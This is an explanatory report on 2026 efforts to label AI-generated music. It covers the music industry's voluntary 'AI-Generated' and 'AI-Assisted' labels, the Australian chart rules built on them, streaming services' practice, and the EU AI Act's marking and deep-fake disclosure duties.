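# Voluntary Labels for AI Music and Legal Disclosure Rules in 2026

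## Who makes, releases and carries AI music, and who could be made to label it?

AI music is recorded music made wholly or partly by generative AI, which is software trained on existing material to produce new material of the same kind. A person with no musical training can type a sentence into an online service, receive a finished song with vocals and instruments, and send it to the large streaming services. Record companies, streaming services and lawmakers spent much of 2026 working out whether someone should tell listeners that AI was used. On 10 July, eight music organisations announced two voluntary labels for recordings, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted". On 2 August, most of the transparency duties in the European Union's AI Act began to apply, while US states and Congress had rules in force or under debate.

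Two trade bodies led the July announcement. The IFPI (International Federation of the Phonographic Industry) represents more than 8,000 record companies worldwide. The RIAA (Recording Industry Association of America) represents several hundred music companies in the United States and follows legislation on their behalf. Neither can pass a law or add an icon to a streaming service, so the effect of their labels depends on others who handle a recording on its way to listeners.

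### From the prompt to the playlist

When someone makes a country ballad with Suno, one of the largest AI song generators, Suno is a "provider" under the AI Act because it trained the model, built it into a service and offers it under its own name. Suno can record which model produced the file and what the user asked for, but it is much less able to tell how much of the song is human. According to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026), the models that Suno released in September accept audio as well as text, and users can rework single sections, swap lyric lines or extract samples for new tracks. A songwriter could upload a home recording, keep one generated guitar part and re-record the rest elsewhere, and Suno would know only what was done on its own service.

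Some record companies now have a stake in Suno's AI music generator. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno developed its new models with Warner Music, BMG and Believe. Suno also agreed, in a settlement with Warner, to retire its older models. According to ArtistDirect, the partners receive part of Suno's revenue. Universal and Sony, however, are suing Suno over its training data. The recording industry, which wants AI music labelled, therefore includes companies that earn money from it.

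The person who wrote the prompt knows most about how a song was made, including who wrote the words, whether anyone sang and which parts are unedited AI output. The AI Act calls this person a "deployer", unless the use is personal and non-professional. They also have the most obvious reason not to disclose AI use, if a label would reduce plays. Some creators do disclose it. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) lists Breaking Rust and Xania Monet, an avatar for a Mississippi poet, among the self-disclosed AI projects that have reached the Billboard charts. Such disclosure can be minimal, though. PYMNTS's *Who Made This Song?* describes Breaking Rust as a verified Spotify artist with over 2 million monthly listeners, no biography and a creator who never came forward.

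A company called a distributor then delivers recordings and their metadata (such as title, artist and rights holder) to streaming services. PYMNTS notes that AI tracks go through the same distributors as other music and arrive with the same metadata fields. A distributor may not know that a track was made with AI unless it asks or tests the audio.

In April 2026 Oliver Schusser, the vice president in charge of Apple Music, acknowledged that many record companies and distributors may not fully understand how much AI is in their catalogues (AppleInsider, *AI songs are flooding Apple Music*). Four months later Apple nevertheless wrote to the same companies that they were "best positioned to know how their content was created" (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). Both statements can be true, because a record company that paid for the studio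 session knows a good deal about how a track was made, while a distributor that takes files from strangers has to rely on what they tell it.

Streaming services are the least involved in making a song, but they can examine the audio. Apple has built software that Schusser says can tell which AI model a delivered track came from. The French service Deezer has run a detection tool since early 2025 and began tagging albums with AI-generated tracks that June. Such software can analyze only the finished recording, which may not show who wrote the lyrics.

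Listeners usually have only the song to go by. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Deezer (2025) commissioned from the polling company Ipsos, 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a blind test of two AI songs and one human one. The test was short, and Deezer benefits from the finding because it sells its detection technology to others. The follow-up survey gives better evidence about everyday listening. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that 74% of streaming users believed their playlists held no fully AI-generated music, yet nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 brought at least one such track with them. These are different groups, and one track in a large library is enough to count, so the figures do not show how many listeners were wrong about their own playlists, but they make it likely that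 many people play AI music without knowing it. In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music.

### Where a duty could fall

Each company in this chain can say that labelling is another's responsibility. Suno says it will make its songs recognisable but that artists and platforms should decide whether to label them, according to The Next Web's *Suno made AI music a firehose*. Schusser wants "the content providers and the labels to take responsibility", according to an interview quoted in TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’*. The distributors depend on their customers to disclose AI use.

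If lawmakers require generator companies to label AI music, songs can be labeled when they are made, before anyone can forget or conceal where they came from. But The Next Web points out that some rival generators add no watermark, and that open models let people make unmarked music on their own computers. Uploaders know the most about how a song was made, but there are many of them, some are anonymous, and a rule is needed because some are dishonest. Streaming services are few and large, and they control what appears on the screen. But when a song combines human and AI work, such as a human singer over a generated arrangement, somebody would have to tell the service how it was made.

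### Marks for software, labels for people

"Labelling" AI music covers two things, and a file can have one without the other. A machine-readable marking is a signal that lets software detect that a file came from an AI system. A listener-facing label is a notice that people can see or hear without special tools.

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), an expert study for the European Commission, describes the main marking techniques. The simplest is plain metadata, a line of text attached to the file, which anyone can delete or change. A provider can strengthen it with a digital signature, which the provider creates with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The signature is nearly impossible to forge but still easy to remove. C2PA, an open specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance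 and Authenticity, uses signed metadata to record where a file came from and how people have altered it.

A watermark is a change to the sound itself, too slight to hear but detectable with the right software. A stronger watermark survives compression and filtering better but is more likely to become audible. Fingerprinting identifies a recording without changing the file. Software reduces the recording to a compact pattern, traditionally the relative positions of energy peaks across time and frequency, and searches a database for that pattern. This works well, but only for songs already in the database.

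Software can also look for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as regular patterns from the component that turns the model's internal data into sound. Serra and colleagues call this "identification" and use "detection" only for finding a deliberate mark, though "automatic detection" commonly refers to both. They conclude that no single technique meets all the AI Act's requirements and recommend combining signed metadata, watermarks and forensic analysis of unmarked files.

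None of this reaches a listener until somebody turns it into words or an icon. Apple Music introduced AI tags for suppliers in March 2026, and in May it was collecting them without showing them in the app, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*. It did not announce a visible "Made With AI" label until August, and planned to introduce it later in the year. Deezer, by contrast, can tag tracks that carry no mark, because its software analyses the audio. In its August statement, *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno promises watermarks and fingerprints that help other platforms recognise its songs. This is marking, so the platform still decides whether the ballad's listeners see a notice.

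### Standards, codes and mandates

The rules differ in what happens to someone who ignores them. Companies may adopt or ignore a voluntary standard. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) calls the industry labels voluntary and says that the organisations will work with services and distributors to put them into use. Contracts can still make a voluntary standard binding. In August, Apple told suppliers that they must tag any recording with a material AI-made portion. This requirement binds companies that want to be on Apple Music, though Apple used its own tags and no legislature was involved.

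A disclosure mandate legally requires someone to reveal that content was made or altered with AI. The main European example is Article 50 of the AI Act, which sets out transparency duties. A public authority can enforce a mandate against companies that never agreed to it.

A code of practice linked to a law falls between the two. Companies choose whether to sign it, but it sets out how signatories can meet a legal duty they have either way. The EU published one for Article 50 on 10 June 2026, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content ("the Code"), and the European Commission followed on 20 July with non-binding guidelines on how it reads the article ("the Guidelines"). Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two documents, reports that the Guidelines let a provider use one marking technique or several, provided that the result is machine-readable, effective,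 interoperable, robust and reliable. The Code requires signatories to use both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Companies that don't sign need not use both, but their marking must still meet the same criteria.

### Many uploads, few plays

One argument for labels is the volume of AI music. The IFPI's announcement cited two figures from April 2026: AI-generated tracks made up 44% of new music delivered to Deezer, and Apple Music put "100% AI" tracks at more than one-third of its uploads. Within two weeks of the announcement, on 22 July, Belfiore (2026) reported in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* that Deezer's share had passed half for the first time. The earlier figures come from Deezer (2025) and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*, and the latest from Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users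 filter content*.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day on Deezer | Share of new deliveries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | Deezer |
| November 2025 | about 50,000 | 34% | Deezer |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Music Business Worldwide |
| April 2026 | nearly 75,000 | 44% | Music Business Worldwide |
| July 2026 | no figure given here | over 50% | Belfiore |
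| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | Wendel |

The October wording is more careful than July's headline, and suggests that the share is still around half or a little below on an ordinary day. The daily counts and shares imply that Deezer also received roughly 95,000 non-AI tracks a day in November, January and April alike. AI music therefore doesn't seem to have displaced other music over those months, at least in what was delivered to Deezer.

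AI music accounts for only a small share of listening. Schusser put it below 0.5% of usage on Apple Music. (TechRadar reported this as 0.5% of users, which is a different measure.) Deezer puts fully AI-generated music at 1 to 3% of streams, and says that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. If that proportion still held, genuine listening to fully AI-generated music would be 0.15 to 0.45% of Deezer's streams, close to Apple's figure.

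The gap between uploads and plays may not be due only to listeners' preferences. The upload share counts only new tracks, while the listening share covers the whole catalogue, including decades of famous records, so most new human recordings would also have a small share of plays. Deezer also keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, which reduces their plays. These statistics cover only fully AI-generated music, so they give an idea of how many new tracks might carry the "AI-Generated" label, but not how many would carry "AI-Assisted".

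Even a small share of plays affects how royalties are divided. Michigan Public explains that Spotify, Apple Music and several others pay pro rata, so an artist whose catalogue draws 1% of all streams receives 1% of the royalty pool. Every AI stream that counts towards the total, real or faked, therefore lowers what other artists earn per play. Deezer withholds royalties from streams it finds are manipulated, and Apple returns the money it recovers from fraud to the pool, but both have to detect the manipulation first. The Next Web mentions one man who pleaded guilty to using AI songs and bots to collect more than $8 million.

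### Three aims of self-regulation

An industry that writes its own rules while legislators are writing theirs may have any of three aims. It may want to anticipate the law by preparing for rules it expects anyway. A trade body with this aim would probably borrow the law's definitions and build the metadata its members will need when the law applies. The industry may instead want to shape the law, for instance by defining "AI-assisted" early enough for lawmakers to copy the definition. Or it may want to substitute its own scheme for legal rules, in which case it would typically argue to legislators that the voluntary scheme is already enough.

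The eight organisations may have different aims, and those aims can overlap. The IFPI wrote in its announcement that the labels support "compliance with evolving requirements across jurisdictions", which sounds as if the group was anticipating new rules, but a group hoping to shape those rules could have written the same sentence. Record companies also had a commercial reason to want AI recordings distinguished from their own, because both draw on the same royalty pool. They would have had that reason even if no parliament had taken up the subject.

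## What did the music industry announce in July 2026?

On 10 July the eight organisations published a short press release. Its two definitions, which the organisations called "high-level guidelines", total about 70 words, and much of the rest is statements from their leaders. Besides the IFPI and the RIAA, three of the eight represent independent record companies: A2IM in the United States, IMPALA in Europe and WIN worldwide. The others are the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, SAG-AFTRA, a union of about 160,000 performers and media workers, and the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 180 organisations from across the arts. No streaming service or AI developer signed, although listeners would see the labels in streaming apps.

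### Two definitions and two icons

A recording is "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". IFPI and its partners give three examples, joined by "or", so any one is enough: an AI-generated lead vocal, an AI-generated "key instrumental performance", or music made entirely from prompts. If a woman sings her own song over an AI-generated piano accompaniment, her recording would therefore get the same label as a track made by typing a sentence into Suno. Elsewhere in the release, the organisations say the labels will separate "wholly AI recordings" from those in which human artists used AI in limited ways, but the definition groups her recording with the wholly AI ones.

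A recording is "AI-Assisted" if humans substantially created it, it "expresses human creativity" and generative AI supplied "some expressive elements". Humans must also have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. Listeners cannot tell from the label which elements came from AI, though the heads of the IFPI and the RIAA expect to offer more information later.

Both labels apply to individual tracks, so one album could carry both. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno, sued by major labels, says ‘transparency is important’* describes the suggested icons as a black tile with "AI" in white capitals and a white tile with "ai" in lower case. Listeners could tell from either icon that a track involves AI, but they would have to learn what the lower-case letters mean.

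Metadata would carry the information behind the icons from suppliers to streaming services. IFPI and its partners did not specify the metadata fields or format.

The labels cover only the sound recording, and for now they exclude AI used in lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art. Listeners therefore can't tell from either label whether a person or AI wrote the song. For example, a band's recording of a song with an AI-written tune and lyrics needs neither label, but a recording in which software sings a poet's own lyrics gets "AI-Generated".

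### Where the definitions run out

A song made wholly from a prompt and a band recording with a few AI backing vocals are both easy to label. For songs between these two cases, how a song is labelled depends on terms that the organisations did not define.

They did not say how to measure a "primary portion". It could mean most of the running time, most of the parts in the mix, or whatever a listener notices first. A dance track might have a human voice for 20 seconds and generated synthesisers for four minutes, but people might mainly remember the voice. "Creative elements" is equally unclear. An arrangement or a distinctive mix may be creative, but all the examples concern performances or whole tracks.

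The definitions also use two phrases for what may be the same thing. A track is "AI-Generated" if AI produces a "key instrumental performance", while an "AI-Assisted" track needs humans on the "primary instruments". Suppose a rock group records its own voices, guitars, bass and drums and adds a 30-second AI saxophone solo. The saxophone is hardly a primary instrument, which points to "AI-Assisted", but the solo could well be a key performance, which points to "AI-Generated". The wording also fits some music badly. An instrumental has no lead vocal, and many electronic producers program their parts rather than perform them.

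The organisations set no minimum for "some expressive elements". The word "expressive" suggests that technical work such as removing noise does not count, though they gave no examples of exempt uses. They also created no label for human-made recordings. A track without an icon might therefore contain no AI, too little AI to count, or AI only in the songwriting, or its supplier might have declared nothing.

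### No date, auditor or penalty

The organisations said that the labels would be available "in the near future" but gave no start date. They did not say whether the labels apply to recordings already on sale, or who decides on a label when an artist and a record company disagree. Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of the plan, says the labels would rely on artists, record companies and distributors to flag AI use voluntarily.

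In the release, the organisations did not name anyone to check those declarations. The release contains no complaints procedure for listeners who suspect that an unlabelled singer is AI-generated, or for singers whose distributors have wrongly declared AI use, and no penalty for false or missing labels. A press release would not normally include full procedures, and the organisations presented implementation as work still to be done. But on 10 July, a company could endorse the labels without taking on any enforceable duty.

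### What the signatories want from it

The eight organisations agreed on the definitions but described the project differently. The heads of the IFPI and the RIAA called the labels "immediately understandable and easily scalable" and acknowledged that artists use AI creatively in many ways. Mitch Glazier, who runs the RIAA, told the Wall Street Journal that many fans are happy to hear AI music as long as they can tell when a real person is involved. On this view, the labels are neutral information that lets both kinds of music circulate.

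Helen Smith, executive chair of IMPALA, called the labels an initial step towards a "provenance system" that the industry could embrace "as a quality mark". A record of where a recording came from would require far more detail than a choice between two icons. A quality mark also normally certifies something good about a product, whereas the July icons identify recordings that contain AI. Only the absence of an icon could serve as a quality mark, and an icon may be absent just because nobody declared anything.

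SAG-AFTRA, whose members risk losing work to synthetic voices, said that transparency "is only the beginning". Its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said that nobody should use AI to replace, imitate or exploit artists without consent and fair compensation. The labels do not address consent or compensation, so an unauthorised imitation of a famous singer would carry the same black tile as a licensed AI vocal. The Australian Recording Industry Association, or ARIA (2026), which is not one of the eight, drew a similar distinction when it welcomed the labels that day, saying that labelling gives fans transparency but creators rely on copyright for consent and payment.

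Harvey Mason jr., who heads the Grammys, spoke of giving artists "the ability to tell that story", which makes disclosure sound mainly like an opportunity for the artist. The Human Artistry Campaign emphasized listeners, who "deserve to know". These aims conflict when an artist would rather not say how a record was made, and a voluntary label leaves that decision with the artist's side.

### Replies from the streaming services and Suno

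The streaming services responded through their trade association, DIMA (2026), whose members include Amazon, Apple Music, Spotify, TIDAL and YouTube. Its chief executive, Graham Davies, said the association had long wanted "creators, owners, and distributors" to provide accurate and timely metadata. He said he looked forward to more detailed AI metadata, which would help services inform fans, and that members "rely on industry partners" to make this possible. He also mentioned DDEX, a standards body that has developed a format for AI disclosures in music credits.

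So DIMA accepted that its members should help inform listeners, but held the companies that deliver the music responsible for supplying the facts. Music Business Worldwide noted that DIMA did not say whether its members would adopt the two tags. By 13 July no major streaming service had announced plans to adopt them, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026).

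Suno, which Universal and Sony are suing in a case that the RIAA coordinates, replied in a statement quoted by Music Business Worldwide. It called transparency important and said it was investing in tools that "empower artists to disclose" AI use. But it left the decision to disclose to artists and platforms, with no say for the record companies that wrote the definitions.

Both replies are compatible with the labels, but neither commits anyone to using them. DIMA's members are waiting for information from suppliers. Suno would provide tools to help artists provide that information, but the July release does not require them to do so.

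### How the charts put the definitions to use

The definitions first had practical consequences in the rules for official music charts. On 30 July, a day after a coalition including Sony, Universal and Warner outlined the idea, IFPI (2026) issued principles for deciding which recordings made with AI may chart. A recording must be substantially human-made, raise no suspicion of manipulated streams and comply with the law, and its makers must have used an authorised and lawful AI service without breaching its terms. Another condition is that streaming services and other outlets appropriately signal the use of generative AI to consumers, in line with any applicable legislation "and/or industry labelling standards".

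This gives suppliers a reason to use the label, which is still voluntary. It also makes them depend on others, because an artist can declare AI use honestly and a streaming service may still not display the declaration. The principles do not cover what a chart compiler should do in that case.

IFPI applied the principles to the charts it manages directly, which cover 28 markets in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It was working with national groups to extend the principles to 24 more markets, including Germany, France, South Korea and Australia. The United States and the United Kingdom are on neither list.

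On 25 August, Australia's association, ARIA (2026), published detailed rules that use the July definitions to decide chart eligibility, starting with the chart dated 31 August. ARIA's wording is almost identical to the industry labels', but its FAQ gives examples that the July release lacks. The table combines the FAQ with Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts*.

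| Use of AI in a track | How ARIA treats it | Can the track chart? |
|---|---|---|
| AI lead vocal or key instrumental part | AI-generated | No |
| AI backing vocals under a human lead | AI-assisted | Yes |
| AI on a few non-primary instruments | AI-assisted | Yes |
| Human vocal translated with a voice-to-voice tool | AI-assisted | Yes |
| AI mastering, stem separation or drum machines | Negligible use | Yes |
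| AI instrument patches that a person plays | Negligible use | Yes |

The examples place stem separation, which splits a finished mix into its parts, and mastering, the final adjustment of the sound, below ARIA's threshold. Software may also change a human voice considerably, as long as it works from a human performance. But ARIA's explanation seems stricter than its definition. The explanation describes an assisted recording as one that humans created "almost entirely", with AI used in a "minor way", while the July definition requires only that humans created it "substantially". The explanation also makes songwriting relevant again. According to Interspace Music's *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026), a distributor's guide to the rules, an assisted track is one that humans both wrote and performed. A human performance of an AI-written song would therefore need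 no industry label, but it would not match ARIA's description of an assisted track.

These categories are hard to define for every genre. ARIA treats AI drum machines as negligible, which suits a ballad with a quiet beat. But in dance music the drums may be the key instrumental performance, in which case AI-generated drums would disqualify the track.

Fortune (2026) reports that an Australian producer's version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer", with AI-generated vocals and drums, had spent 16 weeks in the Australian top 20 by 25 August and had peaked at number two. If software generated the lead vocal from scratch, the track is "AI-Generated" under the July definition and cannot chart, even though people wrote the song. If the producer used a voice-to-voice tool on a human performance, the track would probably count as "AI-assisted", based on ARIA's examples, although it could sound the same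 to listeners.

ARIA relies on suppliers to identify AI-generated recordings. Interspace Music quotes its answer to how it will identify them as "You tell us." Each submission includes a declaration about generative AI for every track, and ARIA follows up with the rights holder only when someone raises a credible concern. An ineligible track does not count towards its album. An artist can replace the AI parts with human performances, but the result counts as a new recording and does not keep the old one's chart history.

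The July release contains no penalties, but ARIA's Charts Code of Practice (2026) sets some for the charts. ARIA can exclude recordings that are not substantially human-made or that fail to comply with "any industry or legally required AI labelling standards". An otherwise eligible "AI-Assisted" track could therefore lose its place because its supplier left off the label. ARIA may remove a recording retroactively, adjust chart positions, withdraw gold and platinum accreditations and ask for awards back. It can also suspend a supplier's requests to enter recordings until the supplier shows it has corrected the problem.

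The Code also lets a supplier ask for a ruling and, if dissatisfied, appeal to a committee of senior executives from ARIA's member companies. Committee members normally have up to 48 hours to respond, and employees of a member company that brought the dispute may only state its position. ARIA's board then makes the final decision. Disputes and decisions stay confidential unless ARIA authorises disclosure, so people outside a case might never learn of a ruling on what makes an instrumental performance "key".

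For its charts, ARIA did not adopt IFPI's requirement that the AI service be authorised and lawful. According to Music Business Worldwide, ARIA said licensing between major music companies and AI companies was still "a rapidly developing area", although its awards already have this requirement. For now, an Australian artist can chart with an AI backing choir from an unlicensed generator, as long as the recording meets ARIA's other conditions, including compliance with copyright law.

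## What does EU law require for AI-generated music?

The EU's AI Act applies directly in every member state. It allows public authorities to fine the company behind a song generator and, in some cases, the musician who used it.

Two of the four duties in Article 50 affect recorded music. The other two concern chatbots and systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric data. Under Article 50(2), providers such as Suno must mark what their systems produce so that software can recognise it as AI output. Under Article 50(4), deployers must tell people when they have used AI to make a deep fake. Both of these duties can apply to one song, in which case Suno would have to mark the file and the musician would have to label the release.

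How this applies to music depends heavily on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), although only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. On 20 July the Commission approved the content of the guidelines but did not formally adopt them, explaining in a covering communication that it would do so once all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026).

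The reported adoption date of 5 November for the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) is plausible but unconfirmed. The Commission last updated its web page for the guidelines that day. The page describes the text as adopted and offers it in 23 languages, but gives no adoption date. Companies had the July text when the duties began to apply.

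### Marks that software can read

Article 50(2) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text. The European Commission gives a song as an example of generated content, counts instrumental music as audio, and includes AI content mixed with human work. If a singer uploads her vocals and Suno adds a piano accompaniment, Suno must mark the resulting file, regardless of how much of it is human. Article 50(2) has no equivalent of the "primary portion" test in the industry labels.

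However, the duty applies to the AI system's output, which may not be the finished record. Suppose a songwriter exports one guitar part generated with Suno and mixes it with a dozen human performances in ordinary studio software. Suno is required to mark the guitar part, but nobody has to add a new mark to the final mix. A streaming service could detect the generated part only if Suno's mark survived the mixing.

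Providers outside the EU must comply if they offer their systems there, even for free. Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but the Commission excludes open-source components, including models, that are not complete AI systems. Someone who publishes only a music model, for others to run with their own software, may therefore have no duty to mark its output, though the Commission encourages them to build marking in. This leaves a gap in the rules, because people can run such models on their own computers to make unmarked music. A company that modifies another company's generator and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and must mark its output.

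Besides marking AI-generated content, providers must give people who may encounter it a way to check it, with a result they can read. A watermark that only Suno could find would not comply. Article 50(5) requires providers to give this information by the time of a person's "first interaction or exposure". For Article 50(2), the Commission takes this to mean when someone decides to check a file and opens the detection tool, so providers need not show anything to listeners who never suspect that a singer is artificial.

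### The four requirements

The marking and detection methods must together be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable.

A marking method is effective if the provider can detect its own marks and people can tell its system's output from other content. It is reliable if it does this accurately under normal conditions for everything the system can make. A watermark that worked in dense rock music but failed in a quiet flute solo would be unreliable.

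Robustness concerns whether a mark survives changes to the file. The Commission includes both common alterations and deliberate attacks. For a song, these could include compressing the file, changing its speed or adding noise to try to remove the watermark.

Interoperability means marking and detection work across different companies' systems. Ideally, a streaming service could check every delivery with one program, whichever generator made the music. The Commission wants providers to use public standards that anyone can use to build a detector. Until such standards exist for watermarks, it accepts a provider's own tool or a shared one, as long as that tool works with other providers' tools. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the Code's commitment on interoperable watermark detection does not take effect until 2 February 2027.

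Providers must meet the four requirements only as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The European Commission treats feasibility as an objective question, so a company cannot call a technique infeasible just because it lacks the staff to use it. Providers must also update their methods as the technology improves.

A mark that meets all four requirements may still reveal little about how a song was made. Providers do not have to record a file's full history, and the Commission says they should not process information about its creator for marking purposes. A streaming service could learn from the mark that AI made or altered the sound, but not that a poet wrote the words or that a human later replaced the lead vocal.

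### Editing that needs no mark

Providers don't have to mark output when their AI only assists with standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication without generating anything new. A related exception covers AI that does not substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. The Commission's examples include noise reduction, file conversion, equalisation, minor speed changes and dynamic range compression (narrowing the gap between loud and quiet sounds), and they cover much of what mastering software does.

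An edit needs a mark if it materially changes the meaning, style or intent of the original. The Commission's examples include synthesising realistic speech in a specific person's voice. A tool that makes one singer sound like another specific singer does much the same thing, so its output probably needs a mark too.

"Style" is a difficult test to apply to music. Making a folk recording louder is clearly editing, while adding synthesisers and drums clearly generates something new. But a tool might change the tone of a guitar or the character of a voice so much that a folk song sounds like metal, without adding a note. The Commission calls for a case-by-case assessment, in which the provider would have to decide whether the style had changed materially.

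These exceptions apply to individual uses of a system. If Suno cleaned up a noisy demo for one user and generated a song for another, it would have to mark only the song. ARIA treats an AI drum machine as negligible, but neither EU exception seems to cover a drum machine that generates new audio.

### When is a song a deep fake?

Article 50 requires an AI song to carry a label for listeners only if the song is a deep fake (Article 50(4)). Listeners must be able to find the label without taking extra steps, so a musician cannot rely on Suno's watermark.

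The European Commission divides the definition into four tests, and a recording must meet all of them:

1. It resembles something closely. The match need not be exact, and the deployer should compare distinctive features objectively. For a singer, these might include tone, accent and phrasing.
2. What it resembles is "existing".
3. What it resembles is a person, object, place, entity or event. The Commission includes a person's voice and performances under "persons".
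4. It would falsely appear authentic or truthful to somebody.

The fourth test covers more than factual claims. The Commission uses "authentic" to mean that content comes from the source or process it appears to come from, including any real people who appear to have taken part. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. Content can also meet the test if it would mislead only part of its foreseeable audience, such as children or people who know little about AI.

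A realistic clone of a famous singer's voice on a new song would normally meet all four tests. An obviously electronic track with no vocals probably doesn't resemble anyone's performance.

A generated violin solo is harder to classify. The Commission, in discussing films, lists "simulated performances including parts thereof" among the uses of AI likely to mislead an audience. If the same reasoning applies to music, a solo that sounds like a person playing could be a deep fake. But the Commission also accepts that content might not falsely appear authentic if the audience doesn't expect it to be authentic. Pop producers have long used sampled and synthesised strings, so many listeners may not assume a violinist was in the studio.

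### Does an invented singer count?

Many AI songs have a realistic lead vocal that belongs to no real person. Whether EU law requires a label on these songs depends mainly on how "existing" is interpreted in the AI Act's definition of a deep fake, which covers content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events".

On a narrow reading, an invented singer is not an existing person, so the song is not a deep fake. DLA Piper, writing four days before the Commission published its final text, called "existing" the key word in the definition because the rule targets risks such as impersonation and deception. That supports the narrow reading, since an invented singer impersonates nobody. If resemblance to any possible person were enough, almost every realistic AI voice would qualify and "existing" would add very little. Legislators could also have written a broader rule,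 as they did in Article 50(2), which covers synthetic audio in general.

Some of the Commission's examples fit this reading. AI voices for fictional characters in audiobooks and games are not deep fakes if they don't deceive anyone about who the narrator is. The Commission's only example of a musical deep fake involves existing artists.

The Commission nevertheless adopts a broad reading. A simulated person need only be one who "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed", which excludes subjects such as dragons and people who fly unaided. The Commission counts realistic AI-generated personas as "persons" and says fully AI-generated actors are likely to make a film falsely appear authentic. An AI vocalist with a human name and a convincing voice seems to be the musical equivalent.

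Evidence about listeners also supports the broad reading. Almost nobody in Deezer's first survey could tell AI songs from a human one. A listener who believes a woman sang an AI-generated vocal is mistaken about whether a real person took part, which is part of the Commission's test for authenticity. The audiobook example rests on the assumption that nobody is deceived, so it does not help a musician who lets listeners make that mistake.

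The narrow reading is closer to the law's wording, although the broad one fits its purpose better. The Commission cannot change the definition through non-binding guidelines, and a musician facing a fine could reasonably argue that "existing" does not mean "plausible". The Court of Justice may eventually have to decide. For now, Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, expects national authorities to use the Guidelines as their primary reference. A professional musician who releases a realistic AI vocal in the EU would therefore be safer labelling it.

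How an act is presented may also matter, since an openly declared avatar such as Xania Monet is less likely to mislead people than the anonymous Breaking Rust. But someone who hears either act in a playlist may never see the artist page, so a disclosure there may not be enough.

### A lighter rule for artistic works

A musician who releases a deep fake must still disclose it, but will often have some freedom in how. If the deep fake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the musician may disclose it in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission lists music among artistic works.

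The Commission's surprisingly broad example is AI-generated music, in any genre, "resembling the individual style of existing artists". Taken literally, it means an AI ballad in the manner of a well-known songwriter could be a deep fake even if the voice sounded nothing like the songwriter's. Musicians constantly imitate each other's styles, and a style is not obviously a "person". The Commission does not explain the example, but a song in a familiar style would presumably need a label only if it also falsely appeared authentic.

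A song on a music service is easy to recognise as artistic, but the lighter rule is less certain to apply elsewhere. A regulator might regard an advertisement that uses a cloned singer as purely commercial. The Commission says the normal labelling rules should apply to works that both inform and entertain.

A label, including an industry label, also does not make an imitation lawful. The musician must still respect copyright, data protection and any national laws that protect a person's voice.

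Even under the lighter rule, the notice must be clear and appear by the time someone first encounters the song. The Commission rejects notices that are easy to miss, such as those buried under several menus. A line on a credits page that few listeners open might therefore fail. An icon beside the title would probably be enough and would not interrupt the music.

Radio and smart speakers may have no screen to show a label. A draft of the Code called for audible disclaimers on audio-only deep fakes, repeated in longer formats, according to Tech Policy Press. The final Code allows more use of visual notices. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that signatories must use the EU's AI icon or an equivalent where they can display one, and an audible disclaimer where they cannot. The music industry's black and white tiles might count as equivalents if listeners understand them.

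The Code has a separate commitment for artistic works because a spoken warning at the start of every song could hamper the listener's enjoyment. Where people are likely to tune in partway through, as with radio, the Commission says deployers should repeat the disclosure later if possible, but it does not explain how to do that in a three-minute song.

### Who has to label the song?

The deployer is whoever decides to use the AI system and how. Employees who follow instructions are not separate deployers, and a company remains responsible for freelancers who work under its control. A record company that tells a hired producer to clone a voice would therefore be a deployer. The Commission says that a company is not a deployer if it merely commissions an advertisement and leaves decisions about AI to the agency. By the same reasoning, a record company that licenses a finished track from an independent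 producer probably isn't a deployer.

The Commission does not count a streaming service as a deployer if it only carries other people's tracks, because it does not decide how anyone uses AI to make them. The same applies to broadcasters and others that only pass on content. Displaying an AI label does not make a service a deployer either. The Commission "strongly" encourages these companies to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. A service would become a deployer if it generated its own tracks for a sleep playlist, and a provider if it offered users a song generator under its own name.

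Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. It lists prominent marks on deceptive AI audio as one possible measure, but it doesn't require every music service to label AI songs.

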